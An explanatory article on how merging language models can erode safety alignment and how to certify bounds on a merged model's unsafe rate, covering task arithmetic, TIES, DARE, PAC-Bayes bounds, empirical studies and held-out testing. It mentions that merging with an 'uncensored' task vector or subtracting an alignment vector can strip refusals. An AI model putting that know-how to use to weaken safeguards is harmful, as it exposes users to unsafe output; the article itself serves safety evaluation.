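# Formal guarantees on alignment loss in merged models: what can be certified and which bounds are vacuous

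## Model merging, alignment degradation and what counts as a guarantee

Model merging combines the weights of several neural networks (the numbers that training adjusts) into a single network of the same size, without further training. Developers use it to bring separately trained skills together in one model. A language model's tendency to refuse harmful requests depends on the same weights, and a merge can weaken it even while preserving every skill the developer wanted. Anyone who releases a merged model would therefore like a guarantee in the form of a numerical upper limit on how much safety the merge has lost. Several bodies of theory offer bounds of this kind, but they bound different quantities, and some don't yield a number.

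Merging is attractive mainly because it saves resources. *Command A* (2025), the technical report on an enterprise language model, describes teams that each build an expert in one domain and then merge the experts. The merged model answers faster than an ensemble, which runs several models and pools their outputs, and it takes less memory than keeping every expert loaded and routing each query to one of them. Merging is also possible when joint training is not, because many owners publish a fine-tuned model but not its training data, as Yang, Wang and colleagues note in *AdaMerging* (2023). Li, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *Model Merging in Pre-training of Large Language Models*, merged pre-training checkpoints and reported better performance at lower development cost. *From Production Traffic to Post-Training* (2026), a recipe for a company's self-hosted model, merges experts because long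 reinforcement learning in a single domain had made each of them noticeably worse at general tasks.

### From base model to merged model

A merge starts from a *base model*. Developers fine-tune several copies of it, training each one further on narrower data such as mathematics, code or examples of safe behaviour. Each fine-tuned copy whose weights enter the merge is a *parent model*, and the *aligned parent* is the one whose safe behaviour serves as the reference. The resulting single network is the *merged model*.

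Ilharco, Ribeiro and colleagues (2022), in *Editing Models with Task Arithmetic*, supplied the notation that most later work uses. Write $\theta_0$ for the weights of the base model and $\theta_k$ for those of parent $k$. The *task vector* $\tau_k = \theta_k - \theta_0$ records how far fine-tuning moved each weight, and the merged model is

$$\theta_M = \theta_0 + \sum_{k} \lambda_k \tau_k .$$

The coefficients $\lambda_k$ are the *merging weights*. With one parent, $\lambda = 1$ gives that parent and $\lambda = 0$ gives the base model. The parents' shared base model matters a great deal. Song and Zheng (2026) explain in *Model Merging in the Era of Large Language Models* that parents from one base keep their internal units in corresponding positions, whereas averaging two independently trained networks mixes unrelated units and typically ruins the merged model.

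The common methods differ in how they set the $\lambda_k$ and in what they do to the task vectors first. To see the differences on a single weight, suppose the aligned parent lowered it by 0.001 and a mathematics parent raised it by 0.002.

Simple averaging takes the mean of the parents' weights, the formula above with $\lambda_k = 1/n$ for $n$ parents. In the example, this raises the weight by 0.0005, so the aligned parent's change is outweighed. Wortsman, Ilharco and colleagues (2022), in *Model soups*, averaged models that had learned the same task under different training settings. They also tried a "greedy" version that adds a parent only if accuracy on held-out data does not fall.

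Task arithmetic scales the task vectors by a coefficient, usually the same one for all of them, and adds them. The developer tunes the coefficient on held-out data. With a coefficient of 0.4, the example weight rises by 0.0004. Yang and colleagues found that average accuracy across eight image-classification tasks peaked at 69.1% with a coefficient of 0.3 and could fall to unacceptable levels with a badly chosen one.

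*TIES-Merging* (Yadav, Tam and colleagues, 2023) introduces TIES, which is designed to stop the parents' changes from cancelling each other out. It keeps only the largest changes in each task vector (the top 20% by default), picks the direction with the greater total movement for each weight, and averages only the changes in that direction. If both changes in the example survive the trimming, the upward direction wins, the weight rises by the full 0.002 at $\lambda = 1$, and the aligned parent's contribution at that position is lost. The procedure does not test which of the two changes mattered for refusals.

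DARE, introduced by Yu, Yu and colleagues (2023) in *Language Models are Super Mario*, sets a random share $p$ of each task vector's entries to zero, multiplies the rest by $1/(1-p)$, and passes the resulting vectors to any other merging method. At $p = 0.9$, the aligned parent's change of $-0.001$ becomes zero nine times in ten and $-0.01$ otherwise. *Altair-Nidhogg* (2026), a comparison of merging methods on an encoder model, found that without the rescaling, a merge at $p = 0.9$ kept only 22% of the specialists' gains. Yu and colleagues also prove that DARE preserves a linear layer's output on average over the random choice of which entries to drop. Because this result covers only the average output of one layer, it puts no limit on what the finished network does with a harmful prompt.

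AdaMerging learns the coefficients by making the merged model's predictions on unlabelled test inputs more confident (lower in entropy). It relies on the observation that confident predictions also tend to have lower loss. The layer-wise version learns a separate coefficient for each layer of each task vector, so eight task vectors need 1,248 coefficients instead of the task-wise version's 8. Yang and colleagues report 80.1% average accuracy for AdaMerging on the eight tasks, compared with 88.9% for a model trained on all of them jointly.

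Results from such curated sets of parents may overstate how well the methods work. *A Systematic Study of In-the-Wild Model Merging for Large Language Models* (2025) tested six methods on four language models, with twelve fine-tuned checkpoints for each, and found that interference-aware and subspace methods typically did not notably improve on the base model. The parents in that study had overlapping or conflicting objectives, as do an aligned parent and one that complies with every request.

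### Unsafe rate and alignment degradation

Fix a distribution $D$ of prompts and a *judge* $J$, meaning the person, rule or classifier that labels a response safe or unsafe. The *unsafe rate* of a model with weights $\theta$ is the probability that its response $y$ to a prompt $x$ from $D$ gets the label "unsafe":

$$U_D(\theta) = \Pr_{x \sim D,\; y \sim \theta(\cdot \mid x)}\big[\,J(x,y) = \text{unsafe}\,\big].$$

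*Alignment degradation* is the merged model's unsafe rate minus that of its aligned parent $\theta_A$, on the same prompts and with the same judge:

$$\Delta_D = U_D(\theta_M) - U_D(\theta_A).$$

A positive value means the merge is less safe than the parent. *Model Merging Scaling Laws in Large Language Models* (2025) reports attack success rates that can be used directly in the formula, for five fine-tuned versions of Llama 3.1 8B and their merges by task arithmetic. On HarmBench, a benchmark of harmful requests, attacks succeeded 18.4% of the time against the safest of the five. Merging that model with one of the others raised the rate to 45.9%, a degradation of 27.5 percentage points, while merging it with a different one lowered the rate to 13.8%, a degradation of −4.6 points. The sign is therefore not known in advance, and a useful guarantee would distinguish the first merge from the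 second.

### Four quantities that a bound can limit

Papers on merging use the word "guarantee" for bounds on at least four different things.

Task error is the share of wrong answers on the task the merged model is meant to perform. It can fall while safety gets worse, as happened in the first merge above, where accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, rose from 14.8% for the safe expert to 73.2% for the merged model. A tight bound on task error would have been correct there but would not have helped with the harmful requests.

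Average safety loss replaces the safe-or-unsafe label with a score and takes the mean. Theorists like it because a score can vary smoothly with the weights, which a yes-or-no label cannot. But the average and the unsafe rate can rank models in opposite orders. Ilharco and colleagues measured the toxicity of a thousand generations from several versions of GPT-2 Large. The original model produced toxic text 4.8% of the time, with a mean toxicity score of 0.06. A version that they had trained by gradient ascent, pushing the loss on toxic text up, produced none, yet its mean score was 0.45. (It had also stopped being a usable language model, which is a reminder that a broken network can have an excellent unsafe rate.)

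An average score can be converted into a bound on the unsafe rate, but not the other way around. If scores are never negative and the judge calls a response unsafe once its score reaches a cutoff $t$, the unsafe rate is at most the average score divided by $t$. With a cutoff of 0.5, an average of 0.06 caps the unsafe rate at 12%, and an average of 0.45 caps it at 90%, which is nearly uninformative.

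Alignment degradation is measured using the unsafe rate on a fixed prompt distribution, which can be estimated from a sample of prompts. Its weakness is that the result can change with the prompts. The merge that lost 27.5 points on HarmBench lost 12.2 points on the WildGuard prompts in the same table, where its harm rate was 35.0% and the safe expert's was 22.8%. Applying a bound for one set of prompts to another requires a further argument about how the two relate.

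Worst-case behaviour, which is what an attacker cares about, is the highest probability of an unsafe response over all possible prompts, $\sup_x \Pr[J(x,y) = \text{unsafe}]$. If 100 of 10,000 equally likely prompts always draw an unsafe answer and the rest never do, the unsafe rate is 1% but the worst case is 100%, and someone who finds one of the 100 can use it every time. Sampling cannot rule such prompts out unless the sample covers every prompt or some assumption links the tested prompts to the untested ones. Attackers exploit this limit of sampling with jailbreaks, which are prompts built to defeat a model's refusals.

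### Certificates, and bounds that carry no information

A *certificate* is an upper bound, computed from data, that holds with a stated probability under stated assumptions. For the unsafe rate of a merged model it is a number $B(S)$, worked out from a sample $S$ of judged responses, such that

$$\Pr_{S}\big[\,U_D(\theta_M) \le B(S)\,\big] \ge 1 - \delta .$$

The probability is over the random draw of $S$. With $\delta = 0.05$, the bound is too low in at most 5% of such draws.

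Most of the problems lie in the assumptions. The prompts in $S$ must be independent draws from $D$, and the judge's labels must be treated as correct. The merge must also be fixed before anyone looks at $S$, unless the bound explicitly accounts for the choice. This last condition is easy to break without noticing. *From Production Traffic to Post-Training* picks its merge coefficients by grid search, scoring many merged checkpoints and keeping the best. If a team uses its safety prompts in such a search, it can no longer treat them as a fresh sample, because the selected checkpoint may have been chosen partly for how well it suits those prompts.

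Wortsman and colleagues point out that a greedy soup can do no worse than the best single parent on the held-out validation set. This is true by construction, since the procedure rejects any parent that lowers the score on that set. The result resembles a certificate but isn't one, because it covers only the images used for selection and doesn't bound the error on new images.

A certificate can meet the definition and still be useless if its bound is *vacuous*, meaning no lower than the largest value the quantity can take. In *Model Merging is Secretly Certifiable*, Kim, Gouk and colleagues (2025) used 100 labelled examples to learn merging weights for EuroSAT, a set of satellite images. Layer-wise AdaMerging had the lowest test error of the four methods they tried, at 29.2%, but the upper bound on its error rate was 229.5%. An error rate cannot exceed 100%, so the bound guaranteed nothing,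 even though the model classified most test images correctly. For alignment degradation, the largest possible value is usually a little below 100 points. If the aligned parent's unsafe rate is 5%, no merge can be more than 95 points worse, so a bound of 95 points is already vacuous.

An *uncomputed bound* contains a constant that nobody has measured for the model in question, so it yields no number. Song and Zheng state a typical one for the average of two parents: its loss exceeds the mean of the parents' losses by at most

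$$\frac{\beta}{8}\,\|\theta_1 - \theta_2\|^2 ,$$

where $\beta$ (their $L$) caps how quickly the slope of the loss can change from one point in weight space to another. Anyone who has both parents can compute the distance. Suppose its square is 4. The bound is then $\beta/2$, which is 0.05 if $\beta$ is 0.1 and 5 if $\beta$ is 10, and the survey gives no value of $\beta$ for any model. The formula still explains something, namely why parents that stay close together merge better. It cannot tell a developer whether to release a given merge.

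An error bound below 100% is non-vacuous by the usual definition, but it can still guarantee nothing better than random guessing. Kim and colleagues merged variants of Mistral-7B, a language model, and certified an error rate of at most 58.4% on Navigate, a reasoning task with yes-or-no questions. They count this bound as non-vacuous, but random guessing would be wrong only half the time. The merged model's measured test error was 49.2%, so it had hardly any skill to certify.

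Safety has no random-guessing baseline, so it is sensible to judge a bound against what the developer already knew. Suppose the least safe parent has an unsafe rate of 60%. A certificate that the merged model's rate stays below 65% is non-vacuous, but it would not reassure anyone who had hoped to keep the aligned parent's 5%.

### The idea behind PAC-Bayes

Kim and colleagues derive their numbers from a family of results called PAC-Bayes (PAC stands for "probably approximately correct"). Classical bounds on learned models grow with capacity, roughly the variety of patterns the model could have fitted, and for a network with billions of weights this makes them too loose to be useful. PAC-Bayes bounds grow instead with how far learning moved from a starting guess.

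The starting guess is the *prior*, a probability distribution over models that the developer fixes without looking at the sample. When the parents are already fixed, a distribution over merging weights is enough, and Kim and colleagues used a bell curve centred on equal weights for every parent. Learning from the data produces another distribution, the *posterior*, centred on the merging weights that worked well. The *KL divergence* (short for Kullback–Leibler) measures how much the posterior differs from the prior, and is zero when they are identical. The certificate is roughly the error on the sample plus a penalty that rises with the KL divergence and falls as the sample grows.

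This is why merging suits the method so well, and why layer-wise AdaMerging fared so badly. The KL divergence depends on the coefficients that learning changed, regardless of the size of the networks. Kim and colleagues gave each coefficient a variance of 0.05, so shifting one by 0.1 adds 0.1 units of KL divergence. Shifting eight coefficients by 0.1 each adds 0.8 in total, while shifting 1,248 of them adds about 125. With a sample of 100 examples, a total of 0.8 has little effect on the bound, but 125 outweighs every other term.

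The certificate holds even if the prior is a poor guess, but a poor prior increases the penalty and loosens the bound. The only strict requirement is that the prior not depend on the data later used in the bound. The standard certificate applies to the posterior as a whole, so it bounds the average error of a system that draws new merging weights for every prediction, whereas developers normally ship one fixed merge. Kim and colleagues certified task errors, but the method would also work for safety data if someone collected labelled responses, because a judge's label is also a yes-or-no outcome.

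## Safety measured before and after merging

Measurements of merged models show how much safety a merge can lose, and therefore how tight a bound would have to be for a developer to act on it. An early paper, *Model Merging and Safety Alignment: One Bad Model Spoils the Bunch* (Hammoud, Michieli and colleagues, 2024), showed that merging a misaligned model with aligned ones can compromise the safety of the result. Some later experiments merge only models that are not meant to be harmful, and their results are less uniform.

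### Two safety fine-tunes of one small model

In *Asymmetric Collapse in Model Merging*, Choudhary, Fonseca and colleagues (2026) merged two parent models, both made by safety-training Gemma-3-1B-IT, a small chat model. They trained one parent to grade medical prompts on a four-level scale of harmfulness, using about 9,000 examples from the CARES benchmark. They trained the other to refuse jailbreaks, using almost 262,000 examples from the WildJailbreak dataset. They used the same learning rate, batch size and number of passes over the data for both.

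The team weighted the parents equally and tried four merging methods: linear averaging, TIES, DARE followed by TIES, and SLERP (spherical linear interpolation), which moves between two sets of weights along an arc instead of a straight line. The fine-tuned weights were so close to the base model's that the arc was practically straight, so SLERP and linear averaging gave almost the same model. The table gives Choudhary and colleagues' results in per cent. The last two columns come from a rerun in which both parents had 9,000 training examples.

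| Model | Harm grading correct | Jailbreaks refused | Grading correct, matched data | Jailbreaks refused, matched data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grading parent | 77.0 | 0.8 | 77.0 | 0.8 |
| Refusing parent | 0.8 | 88.0 | 0.4 | 77.0 |
| Linear | 12.7 | 81.1 | 10.5 | 58.8 |
| SLERP | 12.9 | 81.2 | 10.5 | 58.8 |
| TIES | 0.6 | 82.2 | 0.4 | 69.2 |
| DARE-TIES | 0.8 | 85.3 | 20.0 | 29.2 |

In the main run, the merges mostly preserved refusal. If every unrefused jailbreak counts as unsafe, they were 2.7 to 6.9 points worse than the refusing parent. Harm grading fell from 77.0% to at most 12.9%.

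That collapse doesn't show whether the models stopped recognising harm or recognised it and refused to answer. Picking one of four levels at random would be right about a quarter of the time, but the original chat model scored only 0.3%. Scores so far below chance suggest that these models mostly failed to answer with a level at all. The refusal figures have a similar problem, because the grading parent's 0.8% may include many replies that contained a harm grade and no help for the attacker.

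The task vectors of the two fine-tunes were almost exactly at right angles (orthogonal), with a cosine similarity of 0.011 on a scale from −1 for opposite directions to 1 for identical ones. But in every layer the refusal task vector was four to five times as long as the grading one, with lengths of 0.84 to 1.41 compared with 0.20 to 0.35.

In a layer where the refusing parent's change has length 1.2 and the grading parent's has length 0.3, linear averaging halves both. The merged model keeps half of the change that taught the grading parent its task, but it also moves 0.6 sideways, twice the full length of that change. TIES favours the refusing parent even more, because both its trimming and its choice of direction favour large changes. Where the two parents disagreed on direction, TIES used the refusing parent's direction 73.5% of the time.

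The rerun with matched data tested this explanation. Cutting the refusing parent's training set reduced the share of its weights that moved by more than 0.002 from 0.10% to 0.002%. If scale alone explained the loss, harm grading should have recovered. It stayed at 10.5% or below under three of the four methods, and DARE-TIES recovered 20.0% only by losing most of its refusals. Choudhary and colleagues read the rerun as causal support for the role of scale, which seems generous. They acknowledge that the retrained parent was also a weaker refuser, so scale was not the only thing that changed. Rescaling the original task vectors to equal length before merging would be a cleaner test, which they leave to future work.

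The rerun is more worrying for alignment degradation than the main run. Its refusing parent rejected 77.0% of jailbreaks, while the merged models rejected between 29.2% and 69.2%, a loss of 7.8 to 47.8 percentage points. The small losses in the main run evidently depended on one parent outweighing the other.

The team also identified the attention heads (units that pass information between positions in a text) essential to each model. Every merge still relied on 49% to 65% of the heads essential to the grading parent, yet none could grade. DARE-TIES in the main run kept only 5 of the 17 heads essential only to the refusing parent, yet it refused more jailbreaks than any other merge. A merge can resemble a parent internally without behaving like it, which is a problem for any bound that relies on such resemblance.

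These results all come from one model with a billion parameters, one pair of parents and one setting of the merging weights. They show that a merge of two safety fine-tunes can lose either kind of safety, but they give no basis for predicting how much a larger model would lose.

### Adding a skill to an aligned chat model

Most developers merge models to add a skill. *When Skills Meet Safety* (Ma, Shi and colleagues, 2026) presents a benchmark for that case, built on three safety-trained chat models. In each merge, the chat model is both the base model and the aligned parent. The team added either a mathematics task vector or the task vector of a public "uncensored" version, whose maker had removed its refusals. They used four merging methods and five coefficients from 0.2 to 1.0, which produced 120 merged models.

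Each model answered 400 harmful requests from HarmBench. An answer counted as unsafe only if two separate classifiers both classified it as unsafe. On 100 answers that the team labelled by hand, the combined result matched the human labels 84% of the time. The table shows the percentage of unsafe answers that Ma and colleagues report for task arithmetic with a coefficient of 0.6.

| Chat model | Unmerged | With mathematics | With uncensored version |
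|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 19.5 | 10.0 | 46.0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 17.0 | 7.7 | 30.7 |
| Mistral-7B | 48.3 | 65.0 | 59.0 |

The same kind of skill cut the unsafe rate by 9.5 points on Qwen but raised it by 16.7 points on Mistral, where it did more damage than the uncensored version. Ma and colleagues attribute the difference to Mistral's alignment, which was already weak before merging and which almost any merge weakened further.

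The team inspected the answers and traced most of the apparent improvement on Qwen and Llama to requests for copyrighted text. The two classifiers had scored these answers differently for the unmerged and merged models, but an official check for verbatim reproduction cleared them. Most of the improvement was therefore an artefact of the classifiers, and a certificate of negative degradation based on their labels would have reflected that artefact.

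The benchmark also tested the models under attack. With the mathematics skill added, Gemma-2-9B gave unsafe answers to 2% of the plain requests and to 60% of a sample of 50 when the team attacked it. Phi-4-mini, another small chat model, had an unsafe rate of 14% in both conditions. A low unsafe rate on plain requests therefore did not predict a low rate under attack. The merge did not cause Gemma's weakness, because the unmerged model gave unsafe answers 64% of the time under the same attack. Alignment degradation under attack was −4 points, or two fewer unsafe answers out of 50, so a merged model can show no degradation and still be easy to break.

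### Where the measurements disagree

Some of the disagreement over whether merging harms safety comes from which model the merged model is compared with. *Safeguard Fine-Tuned LLMs Through Pre- and Post-Tuning Model Merging* (2025) reports that averaging a model's weights from before and after fine-tuning reduces the safety loss compared with the fine-tuned model, which had already lost some of its safety. The same merged model could still be less safe than the original aligned model, and alignment degradation as defined here refers only to that comparison.

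Studies disagree more substantially about whether the merging method matters. Ma and colleagues found that it hardly did. For a given chat model, skill and coefficient, the four methods stayed within 3.5 points of one another. Kozodoi, Afolabi and Butler (2026), in *Are we Merging the Right Models?*, found large differences between methods. They merged five parents (mathematics, code, instruction following, multilingual tasks and safety) at three sizes of Qwen 3.5, and measured how often the merged models refused HarmBench requests. At the largest size, 4 billion parameters, the refusal rate never exceeded 25.5% with simple averaging but reached 68.5% with TIES.

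The number of parents probably explains the difference. Ma and colleagues added one task vector at a time, so TIES had no conflicting signs to resolve, and linear averaging and task arithmetic reduced to the same formula. With five parents, simple averaging reduces the safety parent's contribution to a fifth, and the other four can interfere with what remains. Kozodoi and colleagues point out that greedy soup, which selects parents by accuracy, may leave the safety parent out. Greedy soup's refusal rate fell as low as 2.0% on the smallest model.

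How long the parents were trained also affected refusal rates after merging. Kozodoi and colleagues saved each parent at several points, up to five times the number of steps that gave its best validation loss. On the 4-billion-parameter model, simple averaging produced a model that refused 25.5% of requests when the parents were taken at their best point, and 6.0% when the longest-trained parents were used. With TIES, refusals rose from 53.5% to 64.0%, so a result for one merging method is weak evidence about another. They do not report how often the safety parent refused on its own, so these figures cannot be used to calculate how much safety was lost in merging.

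No single method was reliably safer. TIES did refuse more than simple averaging in every comparison that Choudhary and colleagues and Kozodoi and colleagues made, but results for DARE-TIES varied. It was among the best at refusing in the five-parent merges and by far the worst in the matched-data rerun on Gemma.

Refusal rates can also miss damage to the quality of a model's text. In *The Pitfalls of Text Degeneration When Aligning LLMs Through Model Merge*, Qing, Hsiung and colleagues (2026) tested merges meant to improve alignment, using sixteen models with 7 to 70 billion parameters. They found that such merges can produce patches of degenerate text even when overall performance appears to improve.

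### The claim that the base model is a safety floor

An argument in *Navigating the Alignment-Calibration Trade-off* (Hu, Minixhofer and Collier, 2025) would make much of this measurement unnecessary. Chat training leaves models far more confident than their accuracy warrants, and Hu, Minixhofer and Collier tried to correct this by merging chat models back towards the pre-trained base models they came from. Here the chat model is the aligned parent, and $\lambda$ is its merging weight.

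The paper tested safety on nine merges, from $\lambda = 0.1$ to $0.9$, for each of Gemma-3-12B and Qwen-2.5-7B. It used ToxiGen, a toxicity benchmark where higher scores are safer, and WMDP, a test of hazardous knowledge where lower scores are safer. It concluded that the base model is a "safety floor" and that any merge with it is "inherently at least as safe as the base model alone".

Their own results don't support this. On ToxiGen, where a higher score is safer, Qwen's base model scored 60.3 and its nine merges scored between 57.8 and 59.3. On WMDP, where a lower score is safer, Gemma's base model scored 56.2 and its nine merges scored between 57.2 and 58.8. The chat models were also safer than the merges on these tests, so each of the 18 merges was less safe on one test than both of the models that went into it.

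The gaps are small, at most 2.6 points, and sampling error could account for some of them. The nine merges on the wrong side are also not independent evidence, because neighbouring merges are nearly the same model and answered the same questions. But "inherently" is a claim about every possible merge, and these sweeps give no reason to believe it. A plausible cause of the WMDP result is that merging can raise accuracy above that of both original models, which is partly why Hu and colleagues recommend it. On WMDP, which tests hazardous knowledge, higher accuracy is the worse result.

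Hu and colleagues support the floor by arguing that publishing a merge adds no marginal risk, because the base model is already public. This argument has some force for determined attackers. When both models are public, withholding a merge does little to stop them, because anyone can download the models and merge them without a graphics processor. Song and Zheng note that someone can also recover an unaligned model by subtracting an alignment task vector from a safety-tuned one.

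Even so, the argument holds only if the merge is no more useful for harm than what is already available, and a base model follows instructions poorly. On an instruction-following test, Gemma-3-12B's base model met the requirements of 19.4% of the prompts, while the SLERP merge at $\lambda = 0.9$ met 76.2%. A merge that has lost some of its refusals but follows instructions well could help an attacker more than the base model does. A better reason to think the added risk is small is that the merge's ingredients are already available.

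When a company replaces its chat model with a merge, its users face the merge's unsafe rate instead of the chat model's. The safety losses relative to the chat model are large. Moving a tenth of the way back to the base model, to $\lambda = 0.9$, lowered Gemma's ToxiGen score by 28.2 points, from 86.4 to 58.2. If the score had changed linearly with $\lambda$, it would have been 82.1. Qwen lost 24.7 points over the same step.

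Such a steep fall could reflect a difference in how the chat model and the merges were tested, particularly since Gemma's instruction following barely changed from the chat model's 77.1%. If the fall is real, moving a short distance in weight space can greatly reduce safety. Hu and colleagues caution users of their technique to test the chosen merge thoroughly, which is sound advice but seems at odds with a floor that holds inherently.

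### Safe parents can make an unsafe merge

Merging safe models can produce an unsafe one. Suppose a toy model has two weights, $a$ and $b$, and gives unsafe answers whenever $ab > 0.5$. The base model is $(0, 0)$ and the two parents are $(2, 0)$ and $(0, 2)$. All three are safe because $ab = 0$. The average of the parents is $(1, 1)$, which is unsafe because $ab = 1$.

One can think of $a$ as knowledge of how to do something dangerous and $b$ as a tendency to answer rather than refuse. The first parent has only $a$ and the second has only $b$. The merged model has both, so it can give dangerous instructions that neither parent would.

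The task vectors here are $(2, 0)$ and $(0, 2)$, which are orthogonal, so neither parent undoes the other's change. Orthogonality does not limit the combined effect of the two changes, and in this example the harm comes entirely from their combination. TIES would not help because there are no opposing signs to resolve. It would keep both changes in full and return $(2, 2)$ at $\lambda = 1$, where $ab = 4$.

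Tuning the merging weights isn't an easy way out either. If the first parent gets weight $1-t$ and the second gets $t$, the merged model is $(2 - 2t,\, 2t)$ and

$$ab = 4t(1-t),$$

which exceeds 0.5 for every $t$ between about 0.15 and 0.85. The safe merges are those that consist almost entirely of one parent.

In real networks too, a task vector can barely overlap with the directions changed by a refusal-removing edit and still reduce safety. Ma and colleagues measured this overlap for one such edit in Qwen2.5-7B. About 0.1% of the mathematics task vector lay in those directions, and the share was about the same for the task vector of a public model whose makers had removed its refusals by ordinary fine-tuning. Adding the second vector with a coefficient of 0.6 raised the unsafe rate from 20% to 47%.

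The toy example shows what a proof has to exclude, but not how common the problem is in real merges. It was rare in the 120 merges of Ma and colleagues. Their grid includes the unsafe rates of both ingredients, because task arithmetic with one task vector and a coefficient of 1 returns the fine-tuned model. No merge was more than two points worse than the less safe ingredient. The merges of Hu and colleagues were each slightly worse than both ingredients on one test.

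Safety certificates for the parent models do not by themselves give a useful bound on the merged model's unsafe rate. Suppose each parent has a certificate that its unsafe rate is at most 1%, with 95% confidence. Both certificates then hold together with probability at least 90%, but they are based on the parents' answers. The merged model is a different function, and neither sample includes its answers. In the toy example, both parents have an unsafe rate of 0% and the merged model has a rate of 100%, so a formula that uses only the parents' rates cannot guarantee a rate below 100%. Adding a certificate for the base model does not help, because the base model, at $(0, 0)$, was also safe.

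Certificates do combine if the developer keeps the parents separate. If a router sends each prompt to one of the two, the system can give an unsafe answer only where the chosen parent gives one, so its unsafe rate is at most the sum of the parents' rates, here 2%. Merging saves memory but loses this guarantee.

Certifying smaller merges first doesn't guarantee that the full merge is safe. For example, if a model with weights $(a, b, c)$ is unsafe exactly when $abc > 0.5$, the parents $(3,0,0)$, $(0,3,0)$ and $(0,0,3)$ are all safe. Averaging any two leaves one weight at zero, as in $(1.5, 1.5, 0)$, so every two-parent merge is also safe. Averaging all three gives $(1, 1, 1)$, which is unsafe.

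Averaging two safe models is guaranteed to be safe if every point on the straight line between them is safe. Theorists can prove that safety carries over in some simplified settings by assuming enough structure, but ordinary fine-tuning doesn't enforce that structure. Without such an assumption, a certificate for a merged model has to be based on that model's own answers.

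## Testing a finished merge on held-out safety prompts

The most direct certificate comes from testing the finished merge on prompts that played no part in making it. The developer freezes the merge, draws the prompts, collects one response to each, and counts the responses that the judge labels unsafe. The Clopper–Pearson formula, published in 1934, turns that count into an upper limit on the unsafe rate.

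### From a count to a bound

Suppose the merged model's true unsafe rate is $u$. Each fresh prompt then yields an unsafe response with probability $u$, so $n$ prompts yield none at all with probability $(1-u)^n$. With 300 prompts and an unsafe rate of 1%, that probability is 4.9%. A developer who sees 300 safe responses can therefore rule out a rate of 1% or more and will be wrong in fewer than 5% of such tests. Setting $(1-u)^n = \delta$ and solving for $u$ gives the zero-failure bound

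$$B = 1 - \delta^{1/n},$$

which is 0.99% for $n = 300$ and $\delta = 0.05$. If $k$ responses are unsafe, $B$ is the rate at which a count of $k$ or fewer would have probability exactly $\delta$:

$$\sum_{i=0}^{k} \binom{n}{i} B^i (1-B)^{n-i} = \delta .$$

| Share of responses unsafe in the test | Upper limit, 300 prompts | Upper limit, 3,000 prompts |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1.0% | 0.10% |
| 1% | 2.6% | 1.4% |
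| 5% | 7.6% | 5.7% |

Some calculators report a two-sided interval, which spends half of $\delta$ on a lower limit and so gives 1.2% for 300 clean responses.

The bound doesn't depend on the model's weights, so it requires no smoothness constant or distance between parents. A 1-billion-parameter model merged by TIES and a 70-billion-parameter model merged by simple averaging get the same bound if they produce the same number of unsafe responses on the test, because that number follows a binomial distribution in both cases. The bound limits only the merged model's unsafe rate. Measuring alignment degradation also requires comparing the merged model with its aligned parent on the same prompts.

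Certifying a low rate of unsafe responses takes many prompts. At 95% confidence, the number needed is roughly 3 divided by the rate to be certified, provided every response is safe. A limit of 1 in 10,000 takes about 30,000 prompts, and 1 in a million takes about 3 million. A single unsafe response among the 30,000 raises the limit to 1.6 in 10,000. The developer cannot then keep adding prompts until the limit falls, because the formula assumes a sample size chosen in advance.

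Freezing the model has to include its generation settings. Nazeri, Schmuck and colleagues (2026), in *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models*, applied the Clopper–Pearson formula to repeated responses to one prompt. The same model gave no harmful responses at a temperature of 0.7 and four at 1.0. Temperature controls how random the sampling is. A certificate obtained with one temperature and system prompt doesn't carry over if either changes.

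### Keeping the best of several merges

Developers rarely test only one merge. Suppose a team tries 20 merges on the same 300 prompts and keeps the one with the fewest unsafe responses. If every merge has a true unsafe rate of 1% and their failures are independent, there is a 63% chance that at least one produces no unsafe responses. The single-model formula would give that merge a certified upper bound of 0.99%, which is below its true rate. Merges of the same parents probably fail on many of the same prompts, which would reduce the 63%, but estimating by how much requires more data.

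A union bound fixes this without any assumption about overlap. The probability that at least one of 20 bounds fails is at most the sum of their individual probabilities of failing, so the team computes each bound with $\delta/20 = 0.0025$ instead of 0.05. The zero-failure limit rises to

$$1 - 0.0025^{1/300} \approx 2.0\% .$$

All 20 limits now hold simultaneously with 95% confidence, so the team can keep whichever merge it likes. The limit rises slowly, with the logarithm of the number of candidates, and is 3.2% for 1,000 candidates.

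The alternative is to choose on one set of prompts and certify on another. With 600 prompts, a team could pick its favourite merge on the first 300 and, if the second 300 come back clean, certify a limit of 0.99%. It could also run all 20 merges on the full 600 with the correction, and a clean result would again certify 0.99%. The limits match because 0.05 divided by 20 happens to equal 0.05 squared. Using all 600 prompts for every merge gives the tighter limit when there are fewer than 20 candidates, and splitting gives it when there are more. Splitting also lets the team search however it likes in the first half. But it certifies only one merge, and if that merge does badly in the second half, the team has no fresh prompts left.

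### Choosing a merging coefficient

Often the candidates differ in one number, such as the coefficient on a mathematics task vector added to the aligned parent. *Learn then Test* (Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, 2021) treats choosing this number as a series of hypothesis tests. The developer first sets a target $\alpha$ for the unsafe rate, then tests, for each coefficient, the hypothesis that the merge's unsafe rate exceeds $\alpha$. If the merge gave $k$ unsafe responses, the p-value is the probability that a model with an unsafe rate of exactly $\alpha$ would give $k$ or fewer. The developer certifies the coefficient if this p-value is small.

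Testing many coefficients requires a correction. The simplest is Bonferroni's, which certifies a coefficient only if its p-value is at most $\delta$ divided by the number of coefficients tested. By the union bound, with probability at least $1-\delta$, all certified coefficients meet the target. The developer can therefore choose among them by any other measure, such as mathematics accuracy, even if it is computed from the same data.

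Fixed-sequence testing avoids dividing $\delta$ among the coefficients. The developer orders them before seeing any results, tests each in turn at the full $\delta$, and stops at the first one that fails. The procedure can certify an unsafe coefficient only if the first unsafe one in the sequence passes its test, which happens with probability at most $\delta$. For a merge, the obvious order starts with the coefficient closest to the aligned parent and moves outwards.

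Suppose ten coefficients from 0.1 to 1.0 are each tested on 300 prompts, with a target unsafe-response rate of 5% and $\delta = 0.05$. A coefficient passes with at most 5 unsafe responses under Bonferroni and at most 8 under fixed-sequence testing. If the first five coefficients give 3, 4, 7, 11 and 2 unsafe responses, fixed-sequence testing certifies 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3, then stops at 0.4. Bonferroni does not certify 0.3, but it certifies 0.5, which fixed-sequence testing never reaches.

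Neither procedure requires the unsafe rate to rise steadily with the coefficient. This matters because merging two safe models can produce an unsafe one at intermediate coefficients, as in the earlier toy example with two weights.

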